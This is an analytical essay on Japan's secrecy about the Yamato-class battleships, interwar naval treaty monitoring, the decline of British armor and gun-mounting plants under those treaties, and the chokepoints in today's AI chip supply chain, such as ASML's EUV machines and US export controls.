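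Unlike Yamato, which floated in its building dock, Musashi had to slide down a slipway in a busy port. A Japanese account in Lawyers, Guns & Money (2023) describes the launch. The yard closed every entrance to the slipway without warning the afternoon before and cut communications with the outside. The workers learned only then when the launch would be. They worked through the night and launched the ship early on the morning of November 1, 1940, with little ceremony, while guards watched the opposite shore.

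The ships also needed equipment that Japan did not have. The navy built a dry dock at Sasebo for fitting out Musashi and obtained a floating crane that could lift more than 300 tons, according to Far Outliers' *Problems of Building the World's Largest Battleships* (2014), which paraphrases an account by Masataka Chihaya. At Kure, the navy deepened the building dock by a meter and installed cranes that could lift up to 350 tons, according to a less reliable blog, World War 2 In Review's *Japanese Super Battleship Yamato*. Each gun weighed 363,000 pounds, more than twice as much as one of Iron Duke's. The turrets came from Kure, so the navy built a ship, Kashino, to carry them to Nagasaki one at a time.

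Anyone who got close enough could have used all of this as evidence. The dimensions of Kashino's hold, for instance, would have revealed roughly how big the turrets were. The secrecy also attracted attention, and by March 1939 American newspapers were reporting 15-mile restricted zones around Japanese shipyards.

The simplest deception was to misname the guns. They had a bore of 46 centimeters, or 18.1 inches, but the navy officially called them the "Type 94 40 cm", according to NavWeaps. The name made them sound like the 16-inch guns of the older battleship Nagato. Even in secret messages, the Japanese called the ammunition "special type 40 cm".

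### What the Americans and British believed

Most of the estimates below come from NavWeaps, which draws on the historian John Prados and others. The December 1936 estimates come from Grew, and the 43,000-ton figure comes from Navy General Board.

| Date | Source of estimate | Tons | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | American attaché | Designs of 45,000 to 55,000 | Not limited to 16-inch |
| Dec 1936 | Attachés in Tokyo | Up to 50,000 | 16-inch or larger |
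| Dec 1936 | British government | – | Japan testing 16- and 18-inch |
| About 1937–38 | British and American governments | At least 43,000 | – |
| Jan 1938 | American attaché | Well over 35,000 | 16-inch |
| About 1938 | British attaché | 45,000 | Probably twelve 16-inch |
| Oct 1942 | US naval intelligence, Washington | 35,000 | Nine 16-inch |
| Spring 1943 | US Pacific Fleet intelligence | – | Nine 17.7-inch |
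| Feb 1944 | American photo interpreters and ship designers | At least 60,000 | Nine 18-inch |
| Aug 1944 | US naval intelligence, Washington | 40,000 | Smaller than 18-inch |
| **True figures** | | **About 63,000** | **Nine 18.1-inch** |

The count of ships was largely accurate. In January 1938 Rogers's successor, Captain Harold Bemis, reported two battleships under construction, a third planned and possibly a fourth. Japan did not lay Musashi's keel until two months later, but it did begin four ships of this type in all. It finished the third, Shinano, as an aircraft carrier and scrapped the fourth before completion.

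Estimates of size and caliber became worse before they improved. In December 1936, almost a year before work on Yamato began, the British ambassador told Grew in confidence that his government had information about Japanese tests of an 18-inch gun. His attaché thought the tests were taking place on specially built monitors. Yet most later estimates gave the ship 16-inch guns. The attachés may have lost confidence in the report. The Italian attaché believed that such a gun had burst during testing, and the Soviet attaché thought Japan could not turn so large a barrel on a lathe without imported machinery. The Soviet attaché had correctly identified where Japan was developing its guns, but he overestimated how much its dependence on foreign tools would limit them.

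Intelligence officers gained new sources during the war but still disagreed. A document captured on Tulagi in the Solomon Islands in August 1942 established that the ships had nine guns. An intercepted message of October 1943 mentioned "special type 40 cm" ammunition, which supported the mistaken 16-inch estimate, as Japan had intended. Radio intelligence helped the US Navy torpedo Yamato that Christmas (Schulz, *Comint and the Torpedoing of the Battleship Yamato*), although the Americans still did not know the caliber of its guns.

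In February 1944 reconnaissance aircraft photographed one of the battleships at Truk, a Japanese base in the Pacific. Photo interpreters correctly concluded that it had 18-inch guns. Ship designers calculated that it must displace at least 60,000 tons, but they then objected that a ship this large would be impractical, partly because it would be hard to dock. Japan had already built docks for ships of that size. In June a prisoner who had been Admiral Yamamoto's clerk repeated Japanese jokes about the "special type" gun. This convinced Edwin Layton, the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, but naval intelligence in Washington still rejected the 18-inch gun in August.

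Weapons and Warfare says that American naval intelligence did not learn the Yamato class's true gun caliber and displacement until after the war. NavWeaps makes a better case that part of the navy knew in 1944. It also cites the historian Samuel Eliot Morison's description of staff officers discussing the range of Yamato's 18.1-inch guns in April 1945, although Morison was writing later and may have supplied the exact figure himself. The mistake seems to have done the Americans little harm, since their aircraft sank Musashi in October 1944 and Yamato the following April, and no American battleship fought either ship.

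### Japan refuses to answer

The London treaty of 1936 relied on shared information because it no longer capped the size of each fleet. Each party reported its building program every year and gave the others a ship's displacement, main dimensions and gun caliber at least four months before laying the keel. The treaty kept the limit of 35,000 tons per battleship but let parties exceed it in certain circumstances, a step British and American officials called "escalation".

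The treaty also lowered the limit on guns from 16 inches to 14, provided that Japan agreed. In December 1936 Britain was seeking a "semi-official" assurance from Japan that it would, according to *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, a State Department telegram published by the Office of the Historian. Japan refused in 1937, and the limit returned to 16 inches.

By early 1938, Britain, France and the United States had heard too many reports of oversized Japanese ships to ignore them. On February 5, each asked Japan for explicit assurances that the reports were false. Two days later, Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told the Commons that without such assurances the three would resume their freedom to build, according to Hansard (1938).

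Japan refused on February 12, arguing that it was not a party to any fair disarmament treaty and that exchanging information was of little use without limits on numbers, according to ibiblio's *Events Leading Up to World War II*. Its ambassador in London nevertheless asked privately what assurances would be enough, but this led to no agreement. The Foreign Office wanted Japan's maximum tonnages and calibers and a promise to stay within the treaty limits. It was willing to keep the figures from Parliament and saw no objection to giving Japan similar information in return, according to *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*.

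The three governments still lacked proof. France said on March 1 that it could not establish with certainty that Japan was building such ships. A week later the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, admitted there was "no completely convincing evidence" (Hull 1938, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). He preferred to justify escalation by the effect of Japan's silence on American security. Later that month he accepted the British procedure, which required the governments to say that Japan had exceeded the limits. He suggested saying that Japan's refusal left them no alternative but to accept the reports (Hull, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*).

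On June 30, 1938, Britain, France and the United States raised the battleship tonnage limit to 45,000 tons and kept the 16-inch gun limit. Britain had wanted a lower figure and promised to stay at 40,000 tons for the time being, according to Hansard. Hull had wanted no upper limit. Germany signed a similar agreement the same day, and Italy joined in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

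Japan's secrecy was only one reason for the change. By late 1937 the US Navy was considering faster battleships, and its early sketches came to just over 49,000 tons, according to Navy General Board. Japan's refusal gave the Navy a legal way to build something close to what it already wanted. In March 1939 newspapers reported that President Roosevelt had approved two 45,000-ton ships. That month the Admiralty told Parliament that it had no information that Japan was building battleships of 40,000 to 45,000 tons, according to Hansard. Britain had already helped raise the limit because of such reports, so the Admiralty probably meant only that it could not confirm them.

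Japan therefore kept the size of its ships secret but could not prevent a response. The secrecy did help Japan, because the other countries responded with a limit nearly 30 percent below Yamato's displacement. But if Japan had really been building 35,000-ton ships, it would have done better to say so.

### Transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that an arms agreement must reveal enough about a country's weapons to show that it is complying, without exposing weaknesses that a rival could exploit. If no level of monitoring does both, the two sides will not agree. They use this to explain why the great powers limited battleships between the wars but not armies or aircraft.

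Their model has one state that might arm secretly and another that watches it. An agreement without inspectors can work if

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau_c(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k+\delta\lambda\,[W_n^B-V_p^B]$$

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which depends on the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period ($\lambda$), how much better success is than being punished ($W_n^B-V_p^B$), and the cost of trying ($k$). On the left, $S$ is what the two sides save by having an agreement, and the bracket is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because the new weapons appear or because the rival's own intelligence detects the attempt first (probability $\tau_c$). The factor $\delta$, slightly below 1, discounts the future.

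Suppose $S$ is 10, the benefit of success is 60, the cost is 1, and discounting is negligible. If cheating has a 5 percent chance of succeeding in each period, the agreement holds as long as intelligence has at least about a 16 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 15 percent, intelligence needs at least about a 76 percent chance. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why slow construction makes an agreement easier to keep.

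Inspectors make detection more likely, but they may also see things unrelated to the agreement. In the early 1930s the Admiralty opposed inspection because it might reveal that British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Revealing this would also have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines. Governments thought they could do without inspectors for battleships but not for aircraft, because civilian aircraft were easy to convert to military use, as Hughes had noted in 1921.

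The Yamato case fits the theory well on the number of ships. Only a few Japanese yards could build such a ship, so the attachés knew where to look, and they correctly counted two. A treaty that capped the number of battleships would have been easy to check.

The theory works less well for limits on size and guns. The Admiralty claimed in 1932 that inspection was unnecessary for gun calibers because there could be "no real doubt" about them, and that any large excess in tonnage would be easy to detect. Japan proved the first claim wrong. The second was half right, because the attachés suspected a large excess but could not prove it or say how large. Yamato did not break any treaty, because Japan was no longer a party to one. If it had been, its refusal to report the ships would itself have been a violation, and the other parties would not have needed to measure them.

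Coe and Vaynman write that the naval treaties made no provision for cooperative monitoring. But their own definition of cooperation includes voluntary reporting, so the 1936 data exchange qualifies, though it was much less intrusive than inspection. Japan objected to the exchange, as their theory predicts. In December 1936 its navy minister said that publishing plans for future years would harm national security. Reporting Yamato's dimensions would have given away the surprise on which the ship's value partly depended.

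Japan left the treaty system because it wanted a larger share of the tonnage. Better monitoring would not have given it one, so the trade-off does not explain Japan's departure.

A treaty may need less reporting if it limits features that outsiders can observe. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* suggests such limits for weapons that use AI. A naval treaty could have capped length and beam, which an attaché had some chance of estimating, but designers would then have built deeper ships with thicker armor.

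## What did the pause in building do to the armor and gun industry?

Under the naval treaties, Britain laid down only two battleships, Nelson and Rodney, between 1922 and 1936, and its armor plants and gun shops had little other work. By the time Britain could build freely again, one company made all the country's heavy gun mountings.

### Britain's shrinking industry

Before the Washington talks, British yards had nearly £12 million of naval orders in hand. Six months after the signing they had £721,000, according to *Planning and profits* (Miller, 2015), a thesis on British naval arms makers. The Admiralty canceled four giant battlecruisers, any one of which would have kept a yard busy for years. From 1922 to 1931 private yards won orders for only nine cruisers, because the state dockyards built the rest.

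Merchant shipbuilding slumped at the same time, so the firms could not survive on civilian work. Beardmore tried cars, motorcycles, locomotives and aircraft, but still collapsed in 1930. The Coventry Ordnance Works, the third maker of heavy mountings, closed in 1925.

Armstrong was in trouble by then, partly because of a disastrous investment in a Newfoundland paper mill. It agreed to merge its arms and shipbuilding business with that of Vickers, and the new company, Vickers-Armstrong, formally came into existence in October 1927. Vickers men held most of its board seats. Armstrong was still independent in 1925, so Miller seems to be too early in saying that Vickers was already the only British maker of heavy mountings that year.

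The table's later columns rely mainly on a 1933 government survey that Miller reproduces. The yard counts are approximate and include any yard that had built a capital ship or won an order for one.

| Suppliers in Britain | 1918 | 1930 | 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armor | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Heavy guns, including the state works at Woolwich | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Heavy gun mountings | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Capital-ship yards, including two dockyards | About 12 | About 11 | About 10 |

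The number of yards fell least, as one would expect, since yards could also build liners. The other counts understate the decline. The survey described Beardmore as "reduced to nucleus", with only small orders for naval guns, and Vickers as the only firm left that could take large arms orders of all kinds.

Tonnage figures for armor are less certain. If the five plants of 1918 could each make the 10,000 tons a year that John Brown claimed in 1903, their total capacity was at least 50,000 tons a year. By 1936 it was probably less than half that.

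### Paying for idle plant

The Admiralty saw the danger early and in 1924 proposed a £5 million fund to give the private firms work, but the Treasury cut the sum by two-thirds and refused to renew it. The following year Admiral Ernle Chatfield, who oversaw naval procurement, quietly agreed to pay the armor makers more for their small orders. The extra money was to cover "dead charges for plant not fully used but kept in being".

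In November 1926 a member of Parliament pointed out that one of Britain's five armor plants could supply all the cruisers the country might build before 1931. He asked whether the government was helping the makers keep their plants and technical staff until work on heavy ships resumed. The First Lord of the Admiralty replied that "the necessary steps have been completed" but did not say what they were (Hansard, 1926).

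The Treasury had protested when the government's auditor discovered the arrangement. In 1929 the Admiralty paid £60,000, about a tenth of one percent of the naval budget, although it had ordered no armor that year. The scheme then collapsed. The payment might not have been enough to keep every plant in good order, but even a larger subsidy would have been cheap compared with the £7.5 million that a new battleship cost a few years later. The London treaty of 1930 then put off new battleships for another five years, just when the makers had expected construction to resume.

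In 1926 fifteen shipbuilders also set up a secret rota for destroyer orders, drawing lots for their turns and agreeing on prices. Miller thinks the Admiralty tolerated this because cutthroat bidding might have driven yards out of business. The group later became a very profitable price-fixing cartel. But destroyers had neither thick armor nor heavy guns, so the rota did little for the plants that made them, which were the hardest to replace.

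### Mountings and armor after 1936

Britain ordered the five battleships of the King George V class within about a year. The orders were worth almost as much to the private firms as all the naval work those firms had received between February 1922 and September 1931. *New Battleships*, a London press report of October 1936, put the armor for the first two ships at 20,000 tons and £6 million. The tonnage is plausible, but at £300 a ton the armor would have left very little of the ships' cost for hulls and engines once the guns were paid for.

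Five yards built the ships, but Vickers-Armstrong had to supply all fifteen main gun mountings. The dates below come from standard naval histories.

| Ship | Builder | Keel laid | Completed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King George V | Vickers-Armstrong | Jan 1937 | Dec 1940 | 47 |
| Prince of Wales | Cammell Laird | Jan 1937 | Mar 1941 | 51 |
| Duke of York | John Brown | May 1937 | Nov 1941 | 54 |
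| Howe | Fairfield | Jun 1937 | Aug 1942 | 63 |
| Anson | Swan Hunter | Jul 1937 | Jun 1942 | 59 |

Howe took 16 months longer to build than King George V. The queue for gun mountings accounts for at most those 16 months, and probably a good deal less, because from 1940 the government moved workers to escorts and repairs. But the mountings were certainly late and troublesome. When Prince of Wales fought Bismarck in May 1941, Vickers-Armstrong's men were still aboard working on the turrets, and several of the guns failed during the battle.

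The Admiralty's next decisions also suggest that mountings were the slowest item. It designed another battleship, Vanguard, around four 15-inch mountings left over from the First World War, because new 16-inch ones would have taken too long to make. It also completed two cruisers, Scylla and Charybdis, with smaller guns than planned because the right mountings were not available.

Armor was the main shortage for aircraft carriers and cruisers. In 1938 the Admiralty ordered some from the Vítkovice works in Czechoslovakia, which had armored Austria-Hungary's dreadnoughts under its German name, Witkowitz. Accounts of the order differ, but it was probably for 12,000 to 15,000 tons, of which about 10,000 arrived. Germany occupied the area in March 1939 but seems to have let some deliveries continue, presumably because it wanted the foreign currency.

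Some of the Czech plate went into the armored flight deck of the carrier Illustrious, which took 37 months from keel laying to commissioning. Ark Royal, an earlier carrier with much less armor, took 39. The purchase therefore seems to have prevented a serious delay, although the war also gave the builders of Illustrious a reason to hurry.

Britain tried to reopen capacity at home, but much of it was gone. *Planning and Profits* (2018), the book Miller based on his thesis, describes large guns and armor plate as severe bottlenecks in 1937. That year Harold Brown, who ran munitions production at the War Office, wanted to make gun mountings in vacant factories on the Clyde. But according to the book, Beardmore's old shipyard had lost its equipment before 1933, and the waiting list for new machine tools was too long.

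Money still limited how many ships Britain ordered, even though industry limited how fast it could finish them. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of Postan's official history, shows annual spending on naval equipment rising from about £21 million to £83 million in the five years to March 1939. The Admiralty wanted more, but early in 1938 the Cabinet capped the navy's total spending at £410 million over three years. The government had also told the services not to disrupt normal trade, so the Admiralty could not simply take over civilian factories and workers.

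### The United States and Japan

The United States lost private capacity too. The Cramp yard in Philadelphia stopped building ships in 1927 and did not reopen until 1940. But the US government owned more of the essential plant than the British government did. Its Naval Gun Factory in Washington kept making guns and mountings, and its navy yards at New York and Philadelphia built the first two new battleships.

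Armor production remained largely private, though the Navy still had its mothballed works at South Charleston, which got a $50 million expansion in 1941, according to the online exhibit *1939*. By 1940 private companies would not risk paying for the facilities that the Navy's expansion required. That June, Congress let the Navy finance new facilities for building ships and aircraft, according to *Industrial Mobilization and Material Procurement*, part of a US Navy administrative history.

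Japan downgraded its naval yard at Maizuru after the Washington treaty and laid off many workers elsewhere. But it kept the state arsenal at Kure, and in the 1930s rebuilt its older battleships so thoroughly that the arsenal had regular work on heavy equipment. Britain modernized old battleships too, but mostly in the state dockyards, which did not make armor or mountings.

| Country | Last battleship before the pause | First afterward | Keel laid | Completed | Months |
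|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Rodney, 1927 | King George V | Jan 1937 | Dec 1940 | 47 |
| United States | West Virginia, 1923 | North Carolina | Oct 1937 | Apr 1941 | 41 |
| Japan | Mutsu, 1921 | Yamato | Nov 1937 | Dec 1941 | 49 |

Japan's performance was the most impressive, since Yamato was about 70 percent heavier than the British and American ships. Japan's long gap after Mutsu evidently did less harm than one might expect. The British and American ships were close in size, and the six-month difference between them is too small to prove much about state ownership.

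### Treaties, Treasury or firms?

G. A. H. Gordon's *British Seapower and Procurement between the Wars* (1988) and Miller's thesis agree that disarmament badly damaged the industry. According to Miller, the two disagree mainly about who planned the recovery. Gordon concentrates on the Admiralty, while Miller gives more credit to a few industrialists, above all Lord Weir and Sir James Lithgow, who secretly advised the government from 1933.

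Miller compares the Washington treaty to turning off a tap, but he blames much of the decline on the Treasury. In 1924 the Admiralty calculated that it needed at least 46 new cruisers within ten years, which the treaty allowed. Winston Churchill, by then in charge of the Treasury, fought the plan, and in 1925 the Cabinet settled on seven over two years. Miller also blames later Cabinets for ignoring advice to clear the bottlenecks. He thinks fairly modest spending on training and stockpiles would have been enough.

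Miller blames the firms less, though he admits they were slow to see how long the downturn would last. The industry also cut its own capacity from 1930, when National Shipbuilders Security, a company that Lithgow led, began buying surplus yards and shutting them. This made sense for the surviving shipbuilders, who needed fewer competitors, but it left Britain with less shipbuilding capacity a few years later.

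The treaty seems to have caused most of the loss of heavy mounting and armor capacity. Even the full cruiser program would have used guns of 8 inches or less and relatively thin armor, and a single plant could have made much of it. But the Treasury could have paid to keep the special plant in reserve. Without the treaty, the Treasury would still have been unlikely to pay for a steady supply of battleships, so some decline was probably unavoidable.

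Other historians doubt that the decline was so severe. David Edgerton notes in *Warfare State* that Britain launched a million tons of warships between 1928 and 1941, more than any other country. Packard (2009), in *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments*, also challenges the "declinist" view. Miller replies that private yards had averaged 82,000 tons a year in the decade before the naval race with Germany, but less than 28,000 before rearmament got going in 1937. Edgerton is right that Britain still had a very large naval industry by foreign standards. But total tonnage is a poor measure of the capacity to make gun mountings, because a country can launch many cruisers and destroyers while losing the ability to arm several battleships at once.

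### Did lost capacity make the limits safer?

When a government loses armor plants and mounting shops, its rivals have more time to notice a breakout, but they also need longer to respond if they have lost their own. These effects may roughly cancel out if all the parties lose capacity at about the same rate. A government that keeps its plant busy, as Japan did at Kure, gains an advantage without breaking any rule.

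The advantage was smaller than British complaints about the treaties might suggest. Britain, the United States and Japan all laid down their first new battleships in 1937 and completed them within about a year of each other. Britain had five under construction by August 1937, while Japan had not yet begun Yamato. Even Germany, which was rebuilding its industry after Versailles, took about 50 months to build Bismarck.

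Trying to preserve the limits put Britain at a clearer disadvantage. To lay down ships in January 1937, it had to choose their guns well in advance. In late 1935 it chose the 14-inch gun, which it hoped the next treaty would require. When Japan refused that limit in 1937, the United States still had time to switch North Carolina to 16-inch guns, but Britain could not change without a long delay. Japan had been working on Yamato's 18-inch guns since about 1934.

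Because of the long pause, ships built around the First World War would also grow old together. *Early Replacement* reports that seven battleships, 24 cruisers and 83 destroyers would be well over age by 1942. Britain therefore had to replace much of its fleet at once, with an industry that had shrunk for lack of work. A treaty that let each navy replace one old battleship every year or two would have cost more, but it would have kept the mounting shops and armor plants working without changing the ratios between the fleets.

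## Where are the chokepoints in AI chips, and who holds them?

Every country that makes the most advanced chips now depends on a single firm, ASML of the Netherlands, for the machines that print the chips' finest patterns, much as Britain by 1936 depended on one firm for its heavy gun mountings. Several other stages of chip production have only two or three important suppliers, but those suppliers are in different countries, and no government controls them all.

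### From design to data center

Nvidia, an American company, designs its newest AI accelerator, Rubin, with software that arranges billions of transistors, or electronic switches, and checks the layout for faults. Nvidia has no chip factory, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of its processors, building each one in layers on a silicon wafer. Lithography machines print the pattern of each layer, and American and Japanese tools add material, etch it away and inspect the result. South Korean firms supply most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. TSMC mounts the processor and memory side by side in one package. Server makers, many of them Taiwanese, build the packages into racks for data centers.

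The last column of the table estimates how long it would take a large, well-funded country with a chip industry, but no access to the current suppliers, to make a competitive substitute in quantity.

| Stage | Leading firms | Latest share | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon (US); Huawei (China) | Nvidia 62.5%, Google 25.4% of computing power shipped, Apr–Jun 2026 | 3 years for a usable chip, about 10 for a full rival |
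| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (German-owned, based in the US) | About three-quarters between them | 5–10 years |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | More than 10 years |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML; Nikon (Japan) | Mostly ASML | 5–10 years |
| Other tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Varies by type of tool | 2–10 years |
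| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); Intel (US) | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9% of contract chipmaking, Apr–Jun 2026 | 5–10 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue, Apr–Jun 2026 | About 5 years for an existing memory maker |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan); Amkor, Intel (US) | TSMC is the largest for AI chips | 2–4 years |
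| Installation | Server makers: Foxconn, Wistron (Taiwan), Celestica (Canada). Owners: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle (US) | The five owners hold 71% of AI computing power, end of 2025 | 1–3 years |

Only the EUV time estimate rests on expert opinion. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University, told The Korea Herald that China was unlikely to develop a machine for high-volume production within a decade. The other time estimates are rough judgments based on a few precedents. Google has used its own accelerators since 2015, so it took about ten years to reach a quarter of the market. The Chinese memory maker CXMT was founded in 2016 and had 9 percent of the market for DRAM, the memory in HBM stacks, in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). TSMC announced its Arizona plant in May 2020 and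 needed more than four years to start volume production, although it already knew how to make the chips. The share for design software is a commonly quoted estimate, not a recent count.

Nvidia's share depends on whether one measures computing power or counts chips. The 62.5 percent figure is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. By number of chips, the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES expects Nvidia to have only 33.1 percent of the 26 million accelerators shipped in 2027, according to udn's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (2026). The same forecast implies just under half in 2026. Nvidia's share matters a great deal to its shareholders but little to the American government, because its main challengers are American too. Of the five designers Epoch AI tracks, only Huawei is foreign, and Nvidia and Google together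 account for 88 percent of the computing power.

The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking. That figure probably understates TSMC's importance in fabrication, because it includes cheap chips for household electronics and TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is higher. Samsung has used EUV machines for years and still has only 5.9 percent of the contract market. It may have lost some orders for other reasons, but owning the right equipment is evidently not enough, as the Coventry Ordnance Works found with its gun mountings.

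The memory makers can replace one another much faster than an outsider could replace them. SK hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 58 to 50 percent in one quarter, while Samsung's rose from 21 to 33 percent. (EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) notes that the three shares add up to 101 percent.) The investment bank Bernstein thinks Samsung took the lead in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion in sales to SK hynix's $7.6 billion (Kwon, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, 2026). Bernstein inferred this from South Korean export statistics, so the exact figures are uncertain. Both firms are South Korean, so the change leaves the country's position much the same.

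Packaging used to be routine, but it has become harder as accelerators have grown. Conventional methods for placing chips side by side can hold about 2,500 square millimeters of silicon. Broadcom, which designs custom chips for other companies, has a newer method that can hold more than 6,000, with up to 12 stacks of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). The first product to use it combines four processor dies, a fifth die for communications and six memory modules, and one faulty connection can waste all of them.

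At the last stage, Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American cloud companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Racks and data centers are easier to copy than chips, so these companies owe their share more to money and access to chips than to any special skill.

### How EUV machines work

The width of the finest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

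$$w = k\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and $k$ depends on the process. In good production $k$ is about 0.3. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) light has a wavelength of 193 nanometers, and the best DUV machines have an aperture of 1.35, so their limit is about 43 nanometers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. With an aperture of 0.33, the standard EUV machine can print lines about 12 nanometers wide.

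EUV light is hard to make. A generator fires droplets of molten tin, each about 20 micrometers across, into a vacuum at a rate of 50,000 a second, according to *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*. They travel at 70 meters per second, according to ASML, which puts them 1.4 millimeters apart. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, and a much stronger pulse turns the disc into a plasma, a gas of charged particles, at several hundred thousand degrees. The laser knocks up to 13 electrons off each tin atom, and the plasma gives off EUV light along with other radiation. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* compares the mirror that collects this light to the inside of a headlight. The laser amplifiers come from the German company TRUMPF, which worked on them with ASML and the optics maker Zeiss.

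Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Zeiss, also German, makes the mirrors and polishes them to within a fraction of a nanometer, but each one still reflects at most about 70 percent of the light. After ten reflections less than 3 percent is left, which is why the source has to be so powerful. On the way, the light bounces off a mask that carries the pattern before striking a light-sensitive coating on the wafer.

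The complete machine has more than 100,000 components, according to The Korea Herald. ASML took decades to develop it, and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, tried and never succeeded. Ahn says the masks, the films that keep dust off them and the coatings on the wafers also have to work with the machine. A country that copied the machine perfectly would still need suppliers for these.

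Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) puts the price of an EUV machine at $200 million, which looks low. ASML earned €4.1 billion from 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). That averages about $270 million each. The newest version, which has a larger aperture and prints finer lines, costs $400 million.

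ASML (2026) puts its 2026 capacity at about 65 standard EUV machines and plans 30 percent more for 2027. Its target for 2028 is about 110, and it may add a dozen or so. It still expects to fall short of demand in both years, according to Jacob (2026), in *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*. Customers wait more than a year for delivery, and some already want to place orders for 2030. An analyst quoted by Lapedus (2026), in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, expects TSMC to want about 45 machines in 2027 but get 38. If ASML's largest EUV customer cannot buy all the machines it wants, a country starting from nothing would find it very hard to catch up, even without export controls.

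ASML cannot expand quickly either. It has begun building a second site in the Netherlands, but the first phase will not be ready until 2029.

### How DUV machines print finer lines

The best DUV machines use immersion lithography, which keeps a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to focus the light more sharply. They still cannot print lines as fine as EUV can in one exposure, so chipmakers split the pattern across several exposures.

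The simplest way is to print and etch every second line, then print the missing lines in between. With two passes, a process limited to 43 nanometers can make lines about 21 nanometers wide. With four, it can reach about 11, close to what EUV does in one. Another method is to coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then remove the line itself, which leaves two thinner lines in its place. These techniques work. TSMC made its first 7-nanometer chips with DUV machines in 2018. ("7-nanometer" is the name of a generation of chips and does not measure any particular part of them.)

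But each pass has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometers, and each adds more etching, cleaning and handling. Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* cites an analyst who expects more alignment errors and defects than with EUV, and therefore a lower yield (the share of chips that work). As an invented example of how small errors add up, suppose a chip needs 30 extra passes across all its layers and each pass ruins 1 percent of the chips. Since 0.99³⁰ is about 0.74, the factory loses about 26 percent of the chips it could otherwise have sold. If each pass ruins 2 percent, it loses about 45 percent. A layer that needs four passes also occupies the lithography machines four times as long, so the factory needs more of them.

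An industry official told The Korea Herald that with so many exposures "the economics simply don't work". That applies to a company that has to compete with TSMC on price, but a government that wants the chips for strategic reasons can pay for the waste, much as a navy without Krupp armor could accept heavier plates. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research makes a similar point to Kwang and Lee, saying that Beijing can keep funding its chipmakers without worrying about returns. DUV machines are also much easier to get than EUV machines. ASML expects to be able to make about 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026, twice as many as EUV machines, and China accounted for 23 percent of its equipment sales in the third quarter.

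### Divided control

Vickers could build a complete battleship by itself, but no country can make an advanced AI accelerator alone. The United States comes closest, with the leading chip designers, most of the design software, many of the best chipmaking tools, a memory maker in Micron and advanced factories owned by Intel and TSMC. But it has no maker of EUV machines and relies on Taiwan for most fabrication and on South Korea for most HBM. ASML, which makes EUV machines, needs mirrors and lasers from Germany and light sources from Cymer, its subsidiary in California.

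Argentina could choose among five countries for its battleships, but the suppliers of an AI accelerator handle different stages of production and cannot replace one another. A buyer needs every stage, so a government that controls one can block the rest. The Netherlands could stop TSMC from expanding by withholding ASML's EUV machines, although this would hurt ASML's best customers and the Netherlands' own allies. At stages with several suppliers, such as memory and etching tools, a refusal works only if the suppliers' governments cooperate.

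Washington has tried to get around this problem with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which requires an American export license for some goods made entirely abroad with American technology, software or equipment. If a foundry in Taiwan uses American etching tools to make a chip for a restricted Chinese customer, it needs the Commerce Department's permission to sell the chip, even though the chip never enters the United States. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software, so the rule could cover almost all advanced chips.

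The same reasoning applies to the toolmakers. In April 2026 members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt controls as strict as America's. Otherwise the United States would use the rule to impose its own controls on ASML and Tokyo Electron. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, if these companies disobeyed, they could lose access to American technology, be fined or even have assets seized.

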